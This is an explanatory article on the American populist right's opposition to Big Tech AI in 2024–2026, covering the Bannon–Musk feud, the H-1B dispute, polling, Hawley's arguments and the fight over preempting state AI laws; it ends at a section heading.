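# Populist-right opposition to Big Tech AI in American politics, 2024 to 2025

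## Who on the populist right opposed the AI companies, and how did they split from the tech right?

In 2024 and 2025, critics on the populist right turned against the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and against the tech right in Donald Trump's coalition. The populist right is the part of Trump's movement that distrusts large companies and puts American workers, families and national sovereignty ahead of business interests. The tech right consists of founders and investors who backed Trump from 2024 and want fast AI development with little regulation.

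Much of their dispute was over preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the states were writing their own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing those laws, first for ten years and then for five. Opponents called it the "AI amnesty" and used the same name for later attempts at preemption. The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, and in December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The populists also warned about lost jobs, AI companions (chatbots built to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support) and transhumanism, the belief that technology can and should help people overcome natural human limits, including death.

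### The two camps

Steve Bannon ran Trump's 2016 campaign and was White House chief strategist until Trump fired him in 2017. He has held no office since. His influence comes from *War Room*, his daily political broadcast, where he urges his audience to call members of Congress. He was producing 22 hours of it a week, according to Inskeep's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). The leading critic in Congress was Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, took up children's online safety and artists' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene represented a Georgia district in the House until she resigned in January 2026. Mike Davis, a lawyer and former Senate aide, runs the Article III Project, which campaigns for Trump's judicial nominees.

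The other side included Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Ted Cruz. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social network X and founded the AI company xAI. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Cruz, a senator from Texas and chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in Congress for light regulation.

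Neither camp was uniform. In *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Mitchell (2026) distinguishes populists who worry about jobs from religious and family groups, and from conservatives whose main concern is China. Hawley fits all three descriptions. At Trump's request, Blackburn drafted a bill for a single federal rulebook on AI, which the tech right also wanted, but she filled the bill with protections that the industry lobbied against.

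The populists distrusted these companies before they took an interest in AI. For years Republicans had accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of suppressing conservative opinion, and the anger peaked in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Some Republicans then took up antitrust, which had mostly been a cause of the left. According to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*, conservative lawmakers used antitrust largely to press their complaints about speech. The companies later settled those complaints without becoming any smaller.

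### Why technology investors joined Trump

Andreessen had been a Democrat, but Mitchell writes that he gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after President Joe Biden tried to regulate large technology companies. The main grievance over AI was Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. Musk spent far more than Andreessen, roughly $277 million, to support Trump's election, according to Confino's *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence* (2025).

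Investors also wanted foreign engineers. In June 2024 Trump said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that foreign students should receive green cards along with their American diplomas. He rarely repeated the idea while campaigning on mass deportation, so tech investors and populists could each believe he agreed with them on immigration.

The tech right's goals for AI became clearer after Trump took office. In the summer of 2025 Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that opposes strict AI safeguards. The fund ran advertisements in Texas and New York, two states that had passed such safeguards.

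Bannon told Inskeep that the billionaires were at Trump's inauguration because the movement had beaten them, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Andreessen had all "surrendered" after the election. The timing is wrong for Andreessen, who had donated to the campaign before the election.

### The visa dispute of December 2024

The alliance came under strain before Trump took office. On December 22, 2024, he named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump loyalist, called the choice "deeply disturbing". She pointed to a post in which Krishnan had supported lifting the country caps on green cards, according to New Lines Magazine's *Musk and MAGA Fight Over Visas*. No country's citizens may receive more than 7% of the roughly 140,000 green cards issued for employment each year, so Indian applicants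 wait far longer than people from small countries. Lifting the caps would shorten that wait but would not by itself increase the total number of green cards.

Sacks answered that many on the right still supported a limited number of highly skilled immigrants. Loomer then accused Krishnan of donating to Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent, but the donor was another man with the same name.

The argument then moved to the H-1B visa, a different permit that lets employers hire foreigners temporarily for specialist jobs. The government issues 65,000 new visas a year by lottery, plus 20,000 for holders of advanced American degrees. People born in India have received over 70% of approvals every year since 2015. Critics say companies use the visa to fill ordinary jobs at lower pay than Americans would demand. The companies say they cannot find enough skilled workers in the United States.

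Musk, who once held an H-1B himself, wrote on December 25 of a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent". Trump had chosen the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead a cost-cutting task force, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with Musk. On December 26 Ramaswamy went further than Musk and blamed American culture, citing the heroes of 1990s sitcoms, and warned that China would win if the country settled for "normalcy". Many Trump supporters took this as an insult, and the dispute over visa rules turned into a dispute over whose movement it was. On December 27 Musk told a critic, with an obscenity, that he would "go to war" on the issue.

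Bannon joined the dispute the next day. He called the visas a "scam" on his broadcast (Pellish 2024, *Trump defends foreign worker visas, siding with Musk amid MAGA backlash*) and called Musk a "toddler". He objected to much more than the H-1B. Trump had offered foreign graduates a green card, but Bannon wanted to give them an exit visa with their diploma.

Trump took Musk's side the same day, telling the *New York Post* that H-1B was "a great program" and that he had always favored the visas (Ma 2024). In fact, he had promised in 2016 to end the use of H-1B as a source of cheap labor, and in 2020 he temporarily blocked new visas (Oremus 2024).

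The critics got some of what they wanted from the H-1B dispute. On December 29, 2024, Musk conceded a good part of their economic case when he called the program "broken" and proposed a higher minimum salary and a yearly charge to make hiring abroad cost more than hiring at home. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions.

Much of the attack was racist, and both prominent and anonymous people took part. The Independent's *‘Should MAGA stay home in 2026?’* collects posts in which Loomer wrote that white Europeans had built the country, "not third world invaders from India", and claimed that the average IQ in India was 76. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Indian Hate on X* (2025) analyzes 128 hostile posts from 85 accounts, which had drawn 138.5 million views by January 3, 2025. Twelve of the most-viewed posts called Indians a demographic threat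 to white America, and others attacked Sikhs. The Center selected these posts for study, so they show how widely the abuse was seen but not how many of Krishnan's critics held such views. X had suspended only one of the 85 accounts, though New Lines Magazine reported that some white nationalist accounts lost their verification or were removed from X soon after they criticized Musk. Loomer expressed regret when an audience in India confronted her in March 2026.

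### Bannon against Musk

In January 2025 Bannon told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that Musk was "a truly evil guy" and promised to "take this guy down". He said he would have Musk shut out of the White House by Inauguration Day and that Musk should go back to South Africa. Confino notes that Bannon also claimed to have won the visa fight, though Trump had sided against Bannon.

Bannon told Inskeep a few days later that the visas had exposed a "fundamental chasm". He argued that Silicon Valley's billionaires do not believe in self-government, and he called the order they wanted "techno-feudalism". In the same interview he praised Musk for his money, his help to right-wing parties in Europe and DOGE, which Bannon saw as the best chance to dismantle the federal bureaucracy. Through the spring he continued to demand more cuts from DOGE while warning that many Trump voters depended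 on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Trump eventually asked him to stop the attacks, according to New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*.

Musk announced his departure from government on May 28, 2025, after criticizing the cost of Trump's tax and spending bill, which included the moratorium. His temporary appointment was legally limited to 130 days, and Axios reported that he had asked to stay longer and been refused. He and Trump fell out publicly on June 5, when Trump threatened Musk's government contracts and Musk endorsed a call for Trump's impeachment. Bannon told Inskeep and Manuel (2025), in *No ‘going back’ for Elon Musk after calling for Trump impeachment*, that Musk had "crossed the Rubicon". He demanded investigations of Musk's alleged drug use, his ties to China and his immigration status, although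 Musk has been a citizen since 2002. In CBS News' *Steve Bannon calls for federal investigation into Musk after split with Trump*, he also asks whether DOGE had taken government data to feed an AI model.

Bannon had wanted Musk gone for months, but there is little evidence that he caused Musk's departure. Musk fell out with Trump over a budget. Sacks and Krishnan kept their posts and continued to shape AI policy. By January 2026, in his interview with Mitchell, Bannon was again naming Musk among the people who made the other side strong in the White House.

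### The weakening of the left–right alliance

Right-wing populists had found partners on the left who also wanted to break up the largest technology companies. In April 2025 Bannon called Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and pursued Amazon and Meta, one of the country's more important political figures. By November Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor-elect of New York, prepare for office, while Bannon was asking the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

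The split between populists and the tech right had causes beyond ordinary partisanship. Technology companies paid Trump millions to settle disputes over content, gave money for his White House ballroom and sent their executives to his dinners. This weakened Republicans' old grievance about speech, and with it much of their interest in antitrust. AI companies were also driving the stock market to records, and the administration favored deregulation. In November 2025 the Justice Department cleared Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, an economically populist conservative think tank, told Axios that some White House staff shared his concerns about addictive products and market power, but that the people the president listened to on AI did not.

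Axios concluded that the coalition had "fallen apart". That was fair for antitrust, but cooperation on children's safety continued, and Hawley still worked on AI with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both spoke at an event in Washington about the dangers of AI. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon said legislation would take too long and looked to Trump for executive action.

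### What Republican voters thought

Most Republican voters agreed with Bannon and Hawley that government should regulate AI and that states should be free to do so. Fewer thought the issue was as important as the two men did, and the base did not share their objections to Trump's AI policy.

The most direct evidence on state laws comes from polls by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the polling firm YouGov. On June 18, 2025, they asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed an act of Congress that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55% were opposed, 18% in favor and 27% unsure. Among Trump voters, opponents led by more than 20 points, and a larger share were unsure than among Harris voters. The question did not mention competition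 with China or a promised federal standard, the supporters' main arguments. In November 2025 they asked about adding such a block to a military spending bill, and *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% of voters were opposed. The Institute had itself campaigned against preempting state laws, but says it worded its later, larger survey neutrally.

Pollsters with other leanings found similar majorities for regulation in general. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, 77% of Republicans wanted AI rules to put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The wording favored that answer, since few people will choose against the public interest. When Navigator Research, a progressive group, asked more plainly in October whether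 respondents wanted more or less regulation of AI, 61% of Republicans wanted more (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Concern about AI fell among Republicans while Bannon's campaign grew. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults on June 9–15, 2025, half of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, down nine points from 2023 (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Democrats' concern had risen to 51%. Trump's return to office may explain part of the Republican decline. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults that March, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

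That trust extended to Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a sheet of poll results with no named pollster, covers 1,007 likely voters questioned online on September 15–16, 2026. Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI by 73% to 18%. Yet 40% of them approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure, in the same month that he called warnings about AI a "hoax". Concern about competition with China also helped him. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which many Americans saw serious risks in frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. Trump's voters in particular also wanted to stay ahead of other countries, according to that poll.

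AI was also a minor issue for most voters until late in 2026. Navigator Research found that the share of all Americans who placed it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but only to 21%, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Some Republican candidates still took up the issue. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development until the government could catch up. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) contrasts his position with the president's.

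## What did they fear from AI, and how well do the arguments hold?

The populists made four main charges against AI: that it would destroy working people's jobs, that it would concentrate power in a few firms, that its makers were pursuing a transhumanist aim that denies human dignity, and that creating a mind greater than man's is blasphemous. Josh Hawley made the first three in a speech on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of the nationalist right. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, made the charge of blasphemy.

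### Hawley's speech

Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the legendary Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a serpent. He said Silicon Valley's leaders were on the same quest. Many of them quietly believed AI would reinvent human existence, he argued, and this belief, not money, explained their "religious fervor" for it. He traced the belief to Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that humanity could now "transcend" itself through science and called his creed transhumanism.

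Huxley had also written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would direct evolution for everyone else. He argued that transhumanists' desire to overcome common limits and weaknesses means replacing common people. Farmers and construction workers make their living with their bodies, he reasoned, so a world of silicon has no place for them. He said America was founded on the worth and liberty of the "common man", and concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

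He then turned to the common man's liberty. Smartphones and social media had already moved power "from us to them", he said, and AI would do the same across the economy. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", along with taxi and delivery drivers. Factory, fast-food and bank jobs would follow. He warned that this would end with genetically modified "perfect" humans ruling over the rest.

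Hawley made four demands:

- **Work:** Every American should have a right to a vocation, meaning work that can support a family. Most jobs should be reserved for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatments.
- **Data:** Americans should own their data and be able to sue companies that use it without permission. Congress should repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.
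- **Oversight:** Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government should inspect frontier models. Hawley also wanted technical standards to protect children.
- **State laws:** Congress should leave the states free to act while it works on its own rules.

### Jobs

Hawley's most striking number came from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 Amodei said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the same article, Bannon said he expected office and technology jobs for people under 30 to be "eviscerated" and the issue to be a major one in the 2028 presidential campaign.

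The warning spread quickly through pro-Trump media, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*. Bannon told his *War Room* audience that the country had to act early or face mass unemployment. Charlie Kirk, who led the conservative youth group Turning Point USA, predicted "one of the most dramatic job displacements" on his show. On X, Kirk added that the first victims would be white-collar workers, who increasingly voted for Democrats, and that manual workers would probably be spared. Hawley repeated Amodei's figure in September without naming him. Amodei's forecast was about office jobs, but most of the workers Hawley then described were drivers, factory hands and restaurant staff.

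The evidence through late 2026 fits Kirk's version better than Hawley's. It points to weaker hiring of young people for some office jobs, with no general loss of work. The most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. It finds that employment in the exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the others, after accounting for changes affecting whole firms.

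In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data through June 2026, the gap had grown to 19%. Part of it comes from job growth in less exposed occupations. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, employment for this age group had fallen 11% in the most exposed occupations and risen 10% in the least exposed. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more of them. Hawley's proposed reports would therefore miss much of the effect, because a company that leaves a post unfilled has no replaced worker to report.

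Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they account for higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI. The pattern is also stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no crisis among new graduates in one such survey, the government's Current Population Survey. They studied people aged 22–25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school, using data from June, July and August 2026 because graduates look for their first jobs in summer. Unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates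 who wanted a job but were not actively searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop disappears from the exposed occupation but still counts as employed.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertised junior and senior openings in occupations exposed to AI had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior openings should have fallen faster than senior ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

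*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a larger estimate, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Their report calculated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers cautioned that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also relies on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

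Amodei later softened his warning. In a January 2026 essay he wrote of "unusually painful" disruption but avoided specific predictions about the number of jobs, according to *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026). In May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services become cheaper, and people may buy enough of them to increase the demand for lawyers. Amodei said that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time.

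This is the best reply to the fear of mass unemployment, but it depends on workers and employers having time to adjust. Amodei himself said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggests that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or his earlier message had become politically damaging. Amodei's original forecast allowed up to five years, so it could still prove right.

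Some conservatives welcomed automation as a substitute for immigrant labor, which should have appealed to populists. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* calls Hawley's proposal to limit automation "idiotic", because robots could pick fruit and AI could write the code that companies now hire H-1B workers to write. With a shrinking population, the magazine argues, the West can choose between machines and migrants. This is a serious answer to employers who say they need foreign labor, but it offers little to an American trucker or a young American programmer, whose job the same machines could take.

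### Power

Hawley based his argument about power on the past 20 years. He argued that technology companies had collected people's data, sold their attention and decided who could speak online, and that AI would make the same companies stronger. Amodei had explained more precisely how AI could weaken democracy. He told Axios that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". Companies and governments have to take account of people whose work they need. If AI did most of that work, ordinary people would lose that leverage even if they could still vote.

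That danger depends on job losses far larger than any measured by 2026, but Hawley's complaint about data and control of information doesn't depend on job losses, because the companies already had the data and the control.

Opponents of regulation warned that it would let China pull ahead. The American Conservative argues that if the United States hobbled its own industry, Beijing would not follow, and Americans would suffer AI's problems without its advantages. The magazine treats Chinese dominance as the worse danger, but does not refute Hawley's point about concentrated power. Its argument also applies to some of his demands much more than others. Age checks for chatbots would hardly slow research on frontier models, while a ban on driverless trucks would directly limit what American companies could sell. The magazine accepted his ideas on data security and child protection.

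### Transhumanism

Like Hawley, Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, which trains conservative staff and activists, attacked transhumanism at the conference. She told young men of the tech right who were intrigued by gene-edited babies to "throw away your phones and talk to more girls", according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). She also called transhumanism an existential threat to human dignity.

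Hawley's speech is weakest where it argues that AI serves transhumanism because it replaces workers. He said AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". He thus set aside motive, the subject of the first half of his speech, and relied on AI's effects. But tractors and power looms also replaced human labor, and building them didn't require a desire for immortality. A company can automate its warehouse simply to save on wages.

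Hawley connected the two ideas by using "common" in two senses. Illness and death are common because everyone faces them, including billionaires, while "common people" are those without wealth or rank. Someone who wants to cure aging does not necessarily want to get rid of truckers. The caste of genetically modified rulers he feared would require gene editing and a society that kept it for the rich, and automation alone would produce neither.

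Hawley's reading of Huxley is only partly fair. Huxley was a eugenicist, and Hawley quoted him saying that the "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim. But Hawley left out Huxley's claim, in the same 1957 essay, that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, not just an individual here and there.

The American Conservative dismisses transhumanism as a fringe notion, pointing to Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his costly efforts to avoid aging, as someone people laugh at and need not fear. In the magazine's view, Hawley needed a frightening enemy to sell pro-union policies to conservatives, and used transhumanism as earlier politicians had used communism. Hawley spoke of "untold numbers", but neither he nor the magazine offered evidence of how many AI developers hold transhumanist beliefs.

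James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, accused Hawley of inconsistency. In a 2019 article, Hawley had complained that American innovation had shrunk to smartphones and social media, and had called for cures, new forms of travel and exploration of the stars. Pethokoukis (2025) replies in *Luddite's lament* that the industry has since restored American spaceflight, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might help with all three of Hawley's goals. This is a good answer to the charge that technologists have no worthwhile aims, but it does not settle who will gain from AI and who will lose their jobs.

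A voter could support Hawley's demands for data rights or inspections of frontier models without accepting his theory of transhumanism. Brad Littlejohn, who admired Hawley's speech, argues in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* that people can denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology, which politics can still steer.

### Blasphemy

Joe Allen objected to the goal of AI research itself. Bannon wrote the foreword to his book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. In an interview with Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Allen said that developers first make an image of the human mind and then try to make something greater, "a de facto God". He called creating such a mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Allen, who describes himself as a heterodox Christian, said that even a committed atheist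 should find this disturbing.

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said evangelicals believe that God created humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing else should supersede them. He considered this belief the crux of the right's unease about AI.

Other Christians accepted the technology. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down and wanted to see it "accelerating responsibly". One of them, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it. He fears that people will stop using the minds God gave them.

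Hawley's own theology also contains a reply to Allen's objection. He told the conference that human dignity is tied to frailty and that people are "creatures, not gods". If dignity comes from God and does not depend on strength or intelligence, a more intelligent machine cannot take it away. Allen's objection is stronger as a warning about idolatry, because people might defer to such a machine as they would to a god. His appeal to atheists needs another basis, such as the risk that humans could not control what they had made.

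### Hawley's case in 2026

By June 2026 Hawley's focus had moved from transhumanism toward self-government, religious duty and the cost of data centers. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, an article for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) wrote that AI "is not inherently a blessing or a curse" but a tool. He began with Festus, Missouri, where the city council approved a $6 billion data center despite residents' questions about electricity and water. A few weeks later voters removed every council member who was up for reelection. Hawley wanted the law to make companies supply their own power and protect household electricity rates.

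Hawley also asked for less on jobs, and did not repeat in the article his demand to reserve most work for humans. He acknowledged that automation might create opportunities elsewhere and asked the government to track the job market and help people adapt. He still opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thought work gave people dignity as well as money. Amodei had suggested that the government tax AI companies perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models and redistribute the money. Hawley's objection would apply to any such plan that paid people in place of work.

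In a speech to American Compass that month, Hawley told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of "the covenant", meaning the Puritan settlers' promise to live in liberty under God's laws. Hawley (2026), in *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, uses the same history to argue that Americans had never left their economy to the free market alone. He also told the convention of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, that "mega corporations" had lost their moral compass, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). At a Senate hearing in September, he called for making technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with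 much of his party and the White House.

### What Bannon asked for

Bannon's demands on the most powerful AI became stricter, while Hawley's demands on jobs became milder. Bannon did not reject the technology outright. On the day he discussed Amodei's warning in May 2025, he said AI "may have tremendous upside for man", but its dangers were so great that it had to be "reviewed, thought through" before it got out of control.

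In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organized the statement. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) names him as a backer of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which called for prohibiting superintelligence. Susan Rice, a senior official under Obama and Biden, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also supported the declaration.

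In May 2026 Bannon, Steinhauser and the conservative activist Amy Kremer were among more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter asking Trump to control models that companies were already building. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the signers wanted mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They argued that systems able to help design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure should be handled with the same care as nuclear technology and aviation.

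The demand for approval went further than testing because it would let the government keep a model off the market. Even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from that power. The demand is also hard to reconcile with the populists' fear of concentrated power, since the president's appointees would control which models the public could use. The signers trusted Trump with that decision, but later presidents would also have the power to make it.

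The Future of Life Institute also organized the Pro-Human Assembly, the September 2026 event in Washington where Bannon appeared with Sanders. Both attacked the power of technology billionaires, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before the United States turned to regulation at home.

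Bannon's plan at least addressed the objection that regulation would let China win. If China could not get American chips, American companies could slow down without being overtaken. The plan would work only if the export controls held and China could not build good enough chips of its own. It would also make Sanders' treaty harder to reach, because China would have less reason to cooperate with a government that was trying to deny it chips.

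## How did the populist right fight federal limits on state AI laws?

The populists could protect state AI laws without passing any legislation, by stopping Congress from preempting them. They succeeded in the Senate in July 2025 and again that December, when House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump then tried to get around Congress with an executive order.

### How the moratorium would have worked

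The idea for federal limits on state AI laws came from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help to fund. He presented it in a blog post on May 29, 2024, and in testimony to Congress six days later. Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would create no new AI agencies, licensing systems or liability rules, and would override state rules that conflicted with national policy. The R Street Institute says one model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited taxes on internet access and online commerce. The version that reached Congress in 2025 applied only to the states.

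In early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all asked the White House for some form of federal preemption of state AI laws. Google also wanted a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. An unnamed lobbyist says in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* that the moratorium on state AI laws came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies feared asking for one would look greedy. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

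Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium on state and local AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote on May 22, 2025. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. Automated decision systems included any software whose scores or recommendations materially influenced a human decision.

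*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that under the moratorium, states could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could therefore punish a company for fraud committed with a chatbot, but not enforce a law requiring only chatbots to identify themselves.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, admitted on June 3 that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium intact.

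Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd rule limits such bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new infrastructure money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. After a late revision, a state that accepted any of this money also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion program to extend broadband.

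A state could in principle refuse the new money and keep its laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that the commerce secretary could force states to accept it. The money would also have been hardest to refuse in poor, rural states, many of them Republican. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the broadband program, but Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget and New York's 0.3%. Bannon attacked Cruz on this point, saying Cruz would make Republican states choose between protecting people from AI and connecting them to the internet.

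### One rule or fifty

Supporters of federal limits wanted companies to follow one national rule instead of fifty state rules. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They pointed to proposals in New York and Illinois that would require developers to file special reports and undergo regular outside audits. They argued that a large company could afford this, but the costs would add up for a startup.

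Supporters of the moratorium also argued that state laws would help China. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York from handing our future to Communist China". He also worked for an AI startup, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

Opponents answered that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws. Marsha Blackburn told the Senate that it had failed to pass bills on online privacy and on AI copies of artists' voices, while the states had acted. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and later one of the moratorium's main House backers, had conceded in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing."

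The 1998 internet tax law blocked state taxes without creating a federal one, so Obsolete goes too far in describing preemption without a replacement as something Congress had never really done before. But that law was narrow, whereas the moratorium would have covered rules on deepfakes, rent-setting software, chatbots and much else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and usually divides responsibility with the states.

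Supporters of federal limits had trouble showing that state laws contradicted one another. When Obsolete asked for examples, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but did not identify any two laws that a company couldn't comply with at the same time. The complaint about cost is still valid, though, because even compatible laws cost money to follow.

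The argument about China was weaker, since China already regulated AI more strictly than the US federal government did. Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws could reply that China at least has a single set of national rules.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

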